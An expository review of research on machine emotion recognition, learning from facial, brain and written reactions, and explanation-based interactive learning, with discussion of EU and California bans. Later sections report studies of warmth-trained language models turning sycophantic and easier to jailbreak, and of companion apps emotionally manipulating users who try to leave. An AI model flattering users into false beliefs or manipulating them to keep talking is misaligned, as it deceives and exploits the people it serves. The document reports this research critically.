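Real classifiers also misread the face itself. Barrett and colleagues report that automated FACS coding agrees with trained coders more than 90 per cent of the time on well-lit, frontal, posed pictures. In a 2017 competition that used everyday images, the figure fell below 83 per cent.

Dupré and colleagues tested the whole process, from video to emotion, by running eight commercial systems on 937 clips from the two collections and asking 14 people to label the same clips. On average, people matched the official label 72 per cent of the time and the systems 54 per cent. The systems ranged from 48 per cent (CrowdEmotion) to 62 per cent (Emotient). The two best came close to people on posed clips, but most systems did worse on clips of students watching films.

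Of those 470 spontaneous clips, 196 were labelled "happiness" and only three "anger", which is too few to judge how well a system detects anger. A program that always answered "happiness" would have scored 42 per cent. The labels were also the collection makers' own opinions, which nobody had validated, so when a classifier disagreed with a label, either could have been wrong.

Machines have particular trouble with subtle expressions. Dupré and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a forerunner of Emotient's program recognised 89 per cent of intense, stereotyped expressions but only 21 per cent of subtle ones, while people recognised 88 and 79 per cent. A nurse who is mildly annoyed at work is more likely to show a subtle expression than an intense, stereotyped one.

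These products are several years old, and some are no longer on sale. According to Barrett and colleagues, Microsoft's website still said in 2019 that particular expressions universally communicate the emotions its software detected. In 2022 the company announced that it would withdraw the feature, citing the lack of scientific agreement about what emotions are.

### Different errors for different faces

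A system can be accurate on average and still treat some people worse than others. In *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions* (2018), Lauren Rhue compared how two commercial services read photographs of professional basketball players. Face++ rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled equally. Microsoft's service rated Black players as more contemptuous when their expressions were ambiguous, but this difference disappeared as their smiles widened.

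Nobody knows what the players felt, so the study can't show how often either service was wrong. But there is no obvious reason why Black players would be angrier than white players with the same smile. The services may have learned the difference from the people who label training pictures, who can be prejudiced. Rhue's results don't identify the cause, and both services have changed since she tested them.

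A difference of this kind could have serious effects. Suppose a scowl detector flags 20 per cent of Black staff who aren't angry, instead of the 10 per cent in the earlier example. Among 2,000 Black staff, it would wrongly flag 380 people rather than 190, and only about 8 per cent of those flagged would be angry. If managers treated the flags as evidence of a bad attitude, Black staff would be falsely accused twice as often as their colleagues.

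### Adding voice, body and words

More signals should help in principle. In the worked example, a scowl is 3.5 times as common among angry people as among others. If a sharp tone of voice were equally informative and occurred independently of scowling, someone with both would be angry 39 per cent of the time instead of 16. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because people who hide their anger often control their face and voice together.

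In 2015 Sidney D'Mello and Jacqueline Kory reviewed 90 systems that combined signals of emotion, such as face and voice. On average, these systems did about 10 per cent better than the best single signal. The improvement was 12.7 per cent for systems trained on acted recordings but only 4.6 per cent for those trained on natural ones. Actors are supposed to make an emotion obvious, so their faces and voices may match more often than other people's.

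*Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro, 2025) cites a review for the claim that automatic recognition from video, audio and text now matches human accuracy, even on natural material. This means that the systems agree with labels about as well as human observers do, but observers may all misread a person in the same way. Some of the standard test material is also acted. MELD, a widely used test of emotion in conversation, consists of about 13,000 lines from the sitcom *Friends*. Its labels describe what the characters seem to feel, which may not be what the actors felt.

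General-purpose models that accept video have also struggled with broader tests. *MME-Emotion* (2025) gave 20 of them questions about more than 6,000 clips, and the best achieved a recognition score of 39.3 per cent. Its tasks are more varied than a choice among six emotions, so this figure isn't comparable with the results of Dupré and colleagues. Models have improved a great deal since and may now score higher, but a higher score still wouldn't show whether the people in the clips felt the emotions they were labelled with.

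### What language models know about emotion

Language models do much better when somebody describes the situation in writing. Schlegel and colleagues gave six of them, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, five tests that psychologists use to measure people's emotional intelligence. The models answered 81 per cent of the questions correctly on average, compared with 56 per cent for people in the original validation studies. Each model took each test ten times, in December 2024 and January 2025, so all six are now old.

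Two of the tests involve identifying what a character feels. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the right answer is that Alfonso most likely feels relief rather than joy, hope, regret or sadness. The other three tests involve choosing the best way to handle an emotion, for example when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

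The models may have seen some of these questions during training, because researchers had published several of the tests in full. To check for deeper knowledge, Schlegel and colleagues asked ChatGPT-4 to write new versions of all five tests, which a model that had only memorised answers could hardly do well. In studies with 467 people, the new tests were as difficult as the originals, and scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. People found small differences in clarity and realism.

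But the correct answers came from experts or from psychological theory. A model trained on a lot of psychology has an advantage on such a test, and a high score shows that it can reproduce the theory's predictions. Unlike Alfonso, a real employee might have feelings beyond those the test assigns, such as missing his supervisor or worrying about who will replace her.

The written item also supplies most of the observations a system would need, including that the supervisor was unpleasant and that she left. Another test item describes a woman at a concert who laughs with her friends, feels her heart beat faster and wishes the moment would last forever. With a live person, a system has to notice such things, decide which ones matter and manage without those it can't observe. The test with the crying colleague item also has a section on recognising emotion from nonverbal cues, but Schlegel and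 colleagues left it out.

A model can interpret emotion well in text but poorly in photographs. *Capacity of Generative AI to Interpret Human Emotions* tested ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard in 2024. Both scored 97 on a written test of emotional awareness, far above the averages of 56 for French men and 59 for French women. When asked to choose the word that best described a person's state of mind from a photograph of their eyes, ChatGPT-4 did about as well as people, but Bard did little better than chance.

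Written tests mostly measure whether a model knows which emotions are likely in a given situation. This knowledge is valuable because a scowl beside a blocked fire door means something different from a scowl over a crossword. It is most useful in a text conversation, where the user may describe the situation much as a test item does. Even then, a chatbot has only the user's account, which may omit embarrassing details.

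### What the law forbids

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act's preamble justifies the ban partly because of scientific doubts, citing limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability. Barrett and colleagues had earlier used almost the same three phrases to criticise the evidence on inferring emotion from faces. The preamble also cites the imbalance of power at work and in schools, which would remain a reason for the ban even if the technology worked well.

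The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a heartbeat. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, which are not binding, therefore exclude systems that analyse only the content of written messages. They also allow a call centre to track its customers' emotions, though not those of its staff. Detecting tiredness or pain is legal because the act doesn't count these as emotions. The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly and says employers can't use them to justify monitoring staff for stress or burnout. Where the ban doesn't apply, the act classes emotion recognition as high-risk, with the duties that lawmakers have postponed to December 2027.

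California now has a similar law for workplaces. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1883 on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Hunton's *California Enacts New Restrictions on AI-Based Employee Monitoring* (2026) reports. It bars employers from using AI surveillance tools to recognise or predict employees' emotional states, or to collect data from their nervous systems. The law defines these tools to include those that collect communications, so it appears to cover written messages that the EU ban leaves out. It doesn't apply to how schools treat their students.

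California's penalties are much lower, at up to $500 per violation. Employees can't sue directly under the law, but they may be able to claim penalties on the state's behalf under a separate act, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Signs 3 Bills Targeting AI and Workplace Surveillance* (2026). The law has a narrow exemption for employers who need such tools to comply with certain federal rules, for example in defence work.

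A broader exception allows tools that "ensure safety", a phrase the law doesn't define. Before the signing, National Law Review's *California Legislature Takes Aim at AI-Powered Mind Reading, But Questions Remain* suggested that this might permit systems that detect burnout in clinicians, which the Commission's guidelines rule out in Europe. A hospital in either place would find it hard to justify a robot that reads a nurse's surprise so that it can explain a detour, because the European act's preamble lists surprise among the emotions it covers and an unexplained detour rarely endangers anyone. The robot could still show the message about the closed corridor to everyone it meets, or ask the nurse whether she wants an explanation.

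## Does responding to emotion bring a machine closer to what people want?

Even if the hospital robot could read the nurse's feelings perfectly, it would still need a rule for acting on them. Salah and El Ali (2025), in *Affective User Interfaces*, describe a simple scheme in which the system treats the user's emotion as a variable and picks a response to compensate for it. A robot that detects irritation could apologise, take another route or avoid repeating its last action. An apology might make the nurse feel better without stopping the trolley from rattling past her patients.

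### Faces as a source of rewards

Developers want machines to learn from people's reactions partly because deliberate feedback can decline. Gunes and Churamani report that people who train robots praise more than they criticise, sometimes ignore mistakes, and may give less feedback over time. Their faces keep reacting without extra effort.

A robot can score people's reactions using a fixed table, so that a smile adds a point and a frown subtracts one. Riku Arakawa and colleagues did something like this in 2018, when they fed an emotion classifier's output into TAMER, which learns from a trainer's approval. But a smile can also mean frustration, as Cui, Zhang and colleagues point out in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2020).

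It is also hard to tell which action caused a reaction. Suppose the robot passes close to the nurse, brakes two seconds later and beeps a second after that. Half a second after the beep, she frowns. All three actions fall within the window that Deep TAMER allows for a reaction. She may also be frowning at what she thinks the robot is about to do, or at something unrelated to the robot, such as a message on her pager.

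Collecting many reactions helps, because frowns with other causes should occur about equally often after every kind of action. But it takes patience. If nurses frown after 30 per cent of the actions they dislike and 15 per cent of the others, three frowns in ten close passes are just what we would expect from a nurse who dislikes them. Yet the evidence favours that conclusion by only

(0.30³ × 0.70⁷) / (0.15³ × 0.85⁷) ≈ 2.1

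to one. If she told the robot to keep its distance, it would learn more from one sentence than from all ten passes.

Cui and colleagues trained a neural network to predict rewards directly from movements of people's faces and heads. The network never names an emotion, which avoids the dispute over what a scowl means. To get examples with known rewards, they had 17 people watch a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The participants' pay depended on the taxi's score, so they had a reason to care about it, and nobody told them that their reactions would train anything.

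Six of the researchers first tried the task themselves. They watched recordings of the participants' faces next to a version of the game that disguised the objects, then ranked the three kinds of object by reward. On average they put about 60 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The best scored 78 per cent, and one did worse than chance.

The trained network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on new recordings of the same people. The researchers then let a taxi learn live from ten new people's reactions, and in nine of the ten sessions it did better than a taxi driven at random. They also tried the network on reactions to a robot arm that sorted cans for recycling. When they pooled the reactions of 14 people, the network's scores put eight of the arm's performances roughly in order of quality.

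These participants sat in a quiet room with only the machine to watch, whereas a nurse has patients to attend to. Cui and colleagues accept that a practical system would have to work out which reactions concern the robot, and that people's reactions may change along with their expectations. They also warn that someone who knows how the robot learns could pull faces to control it, which might cause trouble for others in a busy hospital.

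Earlier researchers tried to train machines using people's facial expressions. In *Face Valuing* (2016), Vivek Veeriah and colleagues used a manual signal of disapproval to teach a system to evaluate its own actions from the user's expression. Its choices depended only on the user's face, not on the state of the task. Guangliang Li and colleagues (2020) ran a much larger study, in which 561 people trained a character in a version of Super Mario. A network learned to predict people's praise and criticism from their faces, and a simulation suggested that the character could learn from these predictions alone. But the predictions were more accurate when the researchers had told people to use facial expressions, so the method may work less well with reactions that people don't intend as feedback.

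Written reactions also carry some information. *Decoding dynamic emotional valence in GenAI interactions* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 886 exchanges between university students and AI systems that helped them with academic writing. Good answers tended to keep students in a positive mood, and poor answers tended to worsen it. Experts judged the answers, while a language model judged the students' mood, partly from interviews in which the students watched recordings of their sessions and described how they had felt. A chatbot in ordinary use doesn't have such interviews. Students also have no reason to be annoyed by a wrong answer if they can't tell it is wrong.

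### Signals from the brain

Brain signals can make the timing problem easier. When people notice a mistake, their brains produce a characteristic signal within about half a second, called an "error-related potential", which electrodes on the scalp can detect. In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues used this signal to correct a robot choosing between two objects. If the system detected the signal just after the robot chose, the robot switched to the other object. The choice happened at a known moment, so there was little doubt about what the person was reacting to. The system sometimes misread the signal, but its mistakes could provoke a second error signal from the person. In a later analysis, including this second signal made classification much more accurate.

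With only two objects, knowing that one is wrong reveals the right one. Joseph DelPreto and colleagues (2018) extended the method to three targets by adding muscle sensors to the person's arm. The brain signal stopped the robot, and a hand gesture then directed it to the correct target. The robot's success rate rose from about 70 per cent to more than 97, but the correct answer came from a deliberate gesture.

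An error signal also depends on what the observer believes. If a nurse hasn't heard about the builders, her error signal could send the robot back to the closed corridor, just as her thumbs-down did.

### Tutors and robots that adapt to mood

A tutor that detects frustration can change its approach without first learning a reward function. In *A Time for Emoting* (2010), Sidney D'Mello and colleagues compared two versions of AutoTutor, a program that teaches through conversation. One responded only to what students seemed to understand. The other also monitored their faces, posture and replies for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration, and tried to help them manage these feelings. Students who knew little about the subject learned more from the second version, but it gave no such advantage to those who knew more.

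Social behaviour can also fail to help. Gunes and Churamani cite an experiment by James Kennedy and colleagues in which children learned a significant amount about prime numbers from a robot that simply followed a teaching strategy, but not from one that added social and adaptive behaviour. In an experiment by Yuan Gao and colleagues, a robot tutor learned which supportive remarks went with progress and positive reactions, and settled on those. People solved logic puzzles more efficiently with a robot that varied its remarks, and they liked it better, perhaps because repeated remarks can become irritating.

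Gunes and Churamani directly compared reactions with deliberate feedback, using a robot waiter that had to learn where to stand and how to approach people. Twenty-one people tried versions that adapted to their facial expressions, adapted to what they said, or did not adapt. Participants found both adaptive versions more enjoyable and sociable than the non-adaptive ones, and the adaptive versions also positioned themselves more appropriately. Participants liked the version that responded to speech best, and rated it significantly higher for understanding them and adapting to what they said. A customer can tell the robot which way to move, which a grimace doesn't show. Gunes and Churamani conclude that recognising emotion is not enough for adaptation, and suggest combining the two kinds of feedback, which they did not test.

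They had more success with a robot wellbeing coach. Twenty people compared a scripted version with two that adapted to their emotions, one of which also kept updating what it had learned about each person. The participants clearly preferred the version that kept updating and rated it better at understanding how they felt. Feeling understood may be part of what people want from a coach, but the ratings don't measure whether the coach improved their wellbeing.

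### Robots that show how their learning is going

A machine can also display emotion-like signals of its own. People may see a device as fearful if it flinches from their touch, as Salah and El Ali point out, whatever is going on inside it. Joost Broekens and Mohamed Chetouani (2019), in *Towards Transparent Robot Learning through TDRL-based Emotional Expressions*, propose linking such displays to a robot's learning so that people can follow it. Their proposal uses the temporal-difference error, a quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms already calculate:

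δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the total reward the robot predicted before a step, r is the reward it received during the step, and V(s′) is the total it predicts afterwards. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot displays joy when δ is positive, because things turned out better than predicted, and distress when δ is negative.

Suppose again that a delivery earns the hospital robot 10 points and each minute costs it 1. It takes the main corridor, which should take one minute, so it predicts 9 points. After a minute it reaches the builders' barrier. Going by the east wing will take another four minutes, so it now predicts 6 points. With γ at 1, δ is −1 + 6 − 9 = −4, and the robot displays distress. The next day it goes straight to the east wing, takes the four minutes it predicted, and δ stays at zero. A nurse who sees both journeys can infer that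 the robot did not know about the closure on the first day and has since learned the new route.

Broekens and Chetouani argue for this design on theoretical grounds and do not test whether observers predict such a robot better. Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal (2006) ran a related experiment using gaze instead of emotion, in which people taught a simulated character a kitchen task. If the character looked at the objects it was considering, people gave more guidance when it had many options and less when it had few. They evidently used its gaze to judge when it needed help. A distressed face is vaguer than a glance, because it doesn't show whether the trouble is the corridor, the time or the nurse. The display also reflects only the robot's own predictions and rewards, so the robot will look calm while blocking the fire door if it isn't penalised for doing so.

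### When feeling better isn't being better off

The main objection to this is that a person's comfort is a poor guide to their interests. In *This Computer Responds to User Frustration* (2002), Jonathan Klein, Youngme Moon and Rosalind Picard had people use a computer system that frustrated them. Some then used a text program with questions about their feelings and sympathetic replies. They went on using the frustrating system significantly longer than people given a version that didn't address their feelings, or one that only let them report problems and complain. The researchers took this as evidence that a computer can relieve some of the bad feeling it causes. But the system had not improved, and someone who keeps using faulty software because of sympathetic messages may be worse off than someone who gives up on it.

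The same difficulty arises with language models, which developers often train to sound friendly. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026, first released in 2025) tested whether a warmer style affects accuracy. They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten answers and tested them on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

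The original models had error rates between 4 and 35 per cent, depending on the task, and the warm versions made more mistakes on every task. The gap changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a mistaken belief to the question.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
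| Admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| A mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| A mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who felt down asked whether the Earth was flat and said they thought it was. The original model gently corrected them, while the warm one sympathised and agreed. The models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped, so a developer who relied on those tests could have missed the problem.

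To check that warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Instructing a model to be warm had smaller and less consistent effects than training it to be warm. The researchers acknowledge that people may seldom combine emotional disclosures with factual questions, which would make their results too pessimistic. But companion apps may train on more intimate conversations than these.

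Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute the explanation that warmth makes models less accurate. They trained three models on 15,870 conversations from the same public source, using either the original answers or warm rewrites. Training on the original answers reduced accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, or more. A Llama model's accuracy on a test of common falsehoods fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either set. On school mathematics, it fell from 39 to 25 per cent with the original answers but rose to 41 per cent with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between the long conversations used for training and the tests, which were mostly single questions.

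This is a serious challenge, but it doesn't explain why the cold models in the earlier study kept their accuracy after training on the same conversations as the warm ones. Shi and colleagues used unaltered answers from older versions of ChatGPT, and imitating about ten times as many of them may itself have done harm. Training a model on cold rewrites of the larger collection would make the comparison clearer.

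In their second experiment, warmth was partly to blame after all. They trained the models on 4,803 examples chosen to match the skills tested. In one version every answer was warm. In the other the tone suited the task: direct for mathematics, firm when the user held a mistaken opinion, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support. Most scores changed much less than in the first experiment. But on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, uniform warmth lowered all three models' scores by 9 to 23 points, and each model scored higher with the varied tone. The varied tone also made the Llama model resist users' opinions more often, but only 10 per cent of the time, up from 4.

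Training models to be warm may also make them less safe. Ibrahim and colleagues found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. However, *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) found that such training made models easier to trick into producing harmful material. Cheung and Yang reduced the problem by rewriting the users' messages to be disagreeable and pairing them with warm replies that calmed the situation. Ibrahim and colleagues similarly suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists. If these approaches work, models could be warm without becoming less accurate or less safe, provided they also learn when not to give in.

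### Companions and heavy users

For users, the important effects of such systems are those over weeks or months. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues, such as users seeking support or expressing affection, in more than 3 million conversations. Most of the people studied used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional cues. In a survey with 4,076 responses, only a minority considered ChatGPT a friend. An average across all users would therefore reveal little about the people most likely to be affected.

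*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the same group. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, with ChatGPT replying in text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice. People who spent more time with it ended the trial lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialised less. But they chose how much time to spend, so loneliness may be a cause of heavier use as well as a result. Average loneliness fell slightly during the trial, though the researchers could not tell whether ChatGPT was responsible because the trial had no group without a chatbot.

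The random assignment gives better evidence about emotional expressiveness. Among people who spent the same amount of time with the chatbot, those with the engaging voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed. The neutral voice had similar advantages, but with longer daily use, people assigned to it socialised less and had more problematic use than those who typed. So the more emotional design was not clearly more harmful. However, people talked to the engaging voice for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. Comparing people at equal durations leaves out any harm the engaging voice caused by keeping them talking longer.

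Companion apps, which offer friendship or romance, may have a commercial reason to prolong conversations. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues tested how six such apps responded when a user tried to leave. A language model played the user, chatted briefly and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. More than a third of the replies were emotionally manipulative, such as implying that leaving would hurt the chatbot, hinting at something the user would miss, or carrying on as though the user had not said goodbye. One of the six apps showed no manipulation, so it is avoidable. In further experiments with people, manipulative replies kept them talking longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, so a company that took the longer conversations as a sign of satisfaction would be mistaken.

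De Freitas also led some of the research that best supports these apps. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) proposes that companions help more by making people feel heard than by performing well in other ways. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the experiments found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger, and more than watching YouTube, writing in a journal or talking to a task-based assistant. The relief was temporary, but people also felt it in a week-long study.

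Some people may benefit much more. The 2026 review also cites a study in which 3 per cent of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. These are self-reports, and nobody can know what would have happened without the app. But if these users are right, making the app colder to protect its most dependent users might take away something that others badly need.

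## What happens when the three are combined?

Advocates of combining the three methods hope that each will make up for a weakness in the others. If the hospital robot had displayed a message about the closed corridor, the nurse could have given better-informed feedback and saved her thumbs-down for a real fault, such as the noise. If she still frowned after reading the message, the robot could have treated the frown as a sign that the explanation had failed and offered a fuller one.

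Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, argue that people who train a system without knowing how it works risk wasting effort and making the system worse. One of their examples is EluciDebug, a program that sorts email. It shows which words it uses to tell work messages from personal ones, and the user can raise or lower a word's weight. Someone who can only label messages can mark a colleague's note about baseball as personal, but can't tell the program which words it should have noticed. EluciDebug's approach helped users understand the program better and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

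### Correcting the reasons as well as the answers

Explanatory interactive learning extends this idea to models that are too complex to edit by hand. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, applied it to active learning. As well as asking for a label, their method, CAIPI, shows the person the model's answer and an explanation from LIME. (The name comes from caipirinhas, which contain limes.) For the bank's loan model, one round would go like this:

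1. The algorithm picks an application that the model is unsure about.
2. It shows the loan officer the model's verdict and the features that mattered most, such as "approve, because of income and postcode".
3. If the verdict is wrong, she corrects it. If the verdict is right but a reason is wrong, she marks the features that should not count, in this case the postcode.
4. The algorithm copies the application several times with different postcodes, gives every copy the same verdict, and retrains the model with the copies included.

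From the copies, the model learns that the verdict does not depend on the postcode. If the officer marks two features and the algorithm makes five copies for each, one application yields ten extra examples. An ordinary label would not have exposed the problem, because the model's verdict was already right.

Neural networks allow a more direct method. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

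loss = errors in the answers + λ × Σ (A × gradient)² + a penalty for large parameters

The gradient is the output's sensitivity to a feature, and A is 1 for features the person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for all others. If λ is 10, a gradient of 0.3 on the postcode adds 0.9 to the loss, while a gradient of 0.1 adds 0.1. Training therefore makes the model less sensitive to the postcode, as long as its answers don't get much worse. For images, Schramowski and colleagues usually apply the penalty to the gradients that GradCAM uses.

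The researchers' main test used discs of sugar beet leaf, some of which they had infected with a fungus. They trained a network on hyperspectral images, which record many more wavelengths than ordinary photographs. The network distinguished infected leaves from healthy ones with 99 per cent accuracy, which was suspiciously good because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots. GradCAM showed that the network was relying on the agar, the gel around the leaf. The researchers marked the background as irrelevant and retrained the network. They then tested both versions on images in which they had replaced the background with uniform values, so that neither version could use it to classify the leaves.

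| Test images | Original network (% correct) | Corrected network (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99 | 95 |
| Background set to its average value | 81 | 87 |
| Background set to the average of the whole image | 50 | 82 |

The percentages give equal weight to healthy and infected leaves, so 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The original network scored better on unaltered images, so a developer who compared only those scores would have kept it, even though it relied on the gel. Retraining did not always correct the problem, as a network trained on ordinary colour images still relied partly on the background afterwards.

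Schramowski and colleagues also tested a network on small pictures of clothing, to which they added decoy pixels that revealed the right label during training but not afterwards. Without corrections, the network scored 97 per cent on the training pictures and 48 per cent on new ones. Correcting the network with one altered copy of each training picture raised its score on new pictures to 82 per cent, and three copies raised it to 85. But these corrections came from a program that always marked the right pixels, and people will sometimes mark the wrong ones. Schramowski and colleagues admit that even an expert can't be sure what a valid explanation looks like for a leaf in the early stages of disease, so she might tell the network to ignore a real symptom she can't see.

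The method also depends on the explanation being faithful. *Fine-tuning of explainable CNNs for skin lesion classification based on dermatologists' feedback* (2023) cites Teso's own warning that explanations in this kind of learning can be fragile and unfaithful. If LIME leaves out the postcode, the officer can't mark it. Penalising the gradient has a related weakness, because a gradient describes only the effect of small changes, and the model could still respond to large ones. Replacing the background is a better check because it tests the network's behaviour directly, without relying on an explanation.

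### Labellers who see the model's reasons

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, studied how explanations affect people who label training data. They asked 36 online workers to judge from short profiles whether people earned more than $80,000 a year. A model chose the profiles and retrained after every answer. A third of the workers saw only the profile, a third also saw the model's guess, and a third saw the profile, the guess and a bar chart of the features behind that guess. Each worker labelled 20 profiles for a beginner model trained on two examples, and 20 for a more advanced one trained on about 200 more.

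Explanations made no detectable difference to how much the models improved. The beginner models gained about 12 percentage points of accuracy when workers saw explanations, 12 when they saw only the guess and 14 when they saw neither. But the effect on the labels depended on how well the workers knew the task. Workers who had done well in practice gave better labels with explanations than with the guess alone. Those who had done badly gave worse labels with explanations and agreed more often with the model's mistakes, which Ghai and colleagues call anchoring.

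This is weak evidence, because each group had only 12 people and the result was borderline (p = 0.05). But anchoring matters more in training than in ordinary use. A loan officer who accepts a bad recommendation makes one wrong decision, but a labeller who accepts a model's wrong guess adds it to the training data as a correct answer. Teso and Kersting had warned that a model's explanations can be arbitrarily bad early in training, and suggested hiding them for the first few rounds.

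Explanations did help the workers judge the models' progress. On a scale from 1 to 5, workers who saw explanations rated their trust in the beginner model at 2.42 and in the advanced model at 2.99, while the other groups showed no such increase. This is useful because somebody has to decide when a model has learned enough. However, explanations made the work less satisfying for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who were also the kind of people who benefited least from the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested.

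Workers also commented on the explanations. In 81 comments they wanted to change a feature's weight, for example by making marital status count somewhat less, and in 28 they wanted to add, remove or reverse a feature. CAIPI only lets people mark a feature as irrelevant, so it could not have used most of this advice. Because Ghai and colleagues retrained their models on the labels alone, their experiment can't show what the comments would have achieved.

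### Explanations that people can rewrite

*Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents CoExplain, a system that accepts more detailed corrections. CoExplain explains a small neural network with a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The user can rewrite the flowchart, and the software converts it into a network that follows the same rules. She can then ask the software to improve either the thresholds (such as the age at which a rule applies) or the whole layout. She can limit how far the new flowchart departs from her own, and accept or reject the suggested changes.

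The researchers tested CoExplain with 43 participants from a university, using tasks about income, house prices and heart disease. Fifteen could only read the flowcharts, 14 could edit them alone, and 14 could edit them with the system's suggestions. To make participants and the AI disagree, the researchers trained the AI on one part of the data, then taught participants guideline rules from another part. In each of 20 cases per task, participants predicted the AI's answer first without the flowchart and then with it. The table shows averages across the three tasks.

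| Group | Predictions without flowchart (% correct) | Predictions with flowchart (% correct) | AI's accuracy on its original data (%) | AI's accuracy on the guideline data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | 62.9 | 71.1 | 78.9 | 49.5 |
| Edit alone | 84.1 | 90.0 | 59.8 | 71.4 |
| Edit with suggestions | 82.1 | 91.1 | 69.9 | 75.7 |

People who could edit predicted the AI much better than readers did, but they had most of that lead before they saw the flowchart. Seeing it added 8.2 percentage points for readers, 5.9 for people who edited alone and 9.0 for people who had suggestions. The editors' normalised gains were higher, at 37 and 50 per cent compared with 22 for readers, because they had fewer errors left to remove. The editors were predicting rules they had written or approved, while the readers had to predict an AI that contradicted what they had just learned.

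The experiment therefore shows that people can predict a machine after making it follow their own rules, but not that editing helps them understand a machine that follows different rules. Researchers could test this by asking people to predict a model that somebody else had edited. This would also be closer to conditions on a hospital ward, where most nurses would work with a robot that a colleague had set up.

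Editing also lowered the AI's accuracy on its original data, by 19 points when people edited alone and by about half that when the system made suggestions. Accuracy on the guideline data was higher in both editing groups, although the overall difference between the three groups was not statistically significant. Whether editing is worthwhile depends on which kind of data the AI will be used on. In an earlier study by Chen and colleagues, most of the 14 participants preferred rules that made sense to them over more accurate ones. A bank that let its officers edit the loan model might end up with a model that they could predict and approved of, but that was too inaccurate to use.

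The suggestions cut the average editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes. Chen and colleagues estimate that a person would need about 16 minutes to label the 148 patients required to bring the heart disease model equally close to the guidelines. Participants accepted about 90 per cent of the system's edits, and one said he had not insisted on his own structure because he expected the AI's to be better. He may have been right, or he may have been anchored like Ghai's less knowledgeable workers. To find out, researchers would have to include some bad suggestions and see whether people rejected them.

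CoExplain also relies on a flowchart that closely matches the network. In this study, the two gave the same answer about 97 per cent of the time, and the flowcharts were at most four questions deep. Chen and colleagues accept that the method does not extend directly to images or language, so people cannot yet use it to edit a chatbot.

### Learning to pull the right face

Explanations might also help people who use a system that reads emotion. In *I think you need help! Here's why*, Nahulanthran, Vered and colleagues (2024) tested this with 20 people playing a computer game. Players steered a dot across a grid with limited fuel while avoiding obstacles and three enemies that moved at random. The game used a camera to classify their facial expressions, and offered a hint if most of those over two seconds were angry, fearful, sad, disgusted or surprised. The hint revealed the enemies' next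 moves and recommended a move for the player.

The researchers told half the players only that the game would detect emotions and use them to trigger hints. The other half watched a five-minute video about which emotions triggered hints, which facial movements the system associated with each emotion, and how long to hold an expression. During the game, these players could also check which movements the system had detected.

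Players with explanations triggered more hints (an average of 2.76 a round, compared with 0.66) and had fewer collisions (0.32 compared with 0.99). They also reported more trust in the system and accepted more of its hints. But they did not finish more rounds or have more fuel left, perhaps because avoiding an enemy uses extra moves. The test for collisions seems to overstate the significance of the difference. Its statistic is far too large for a comparison of two groups of ten people, so the researchers evidently treated all 180 rounds as independent, even though each person played nine.

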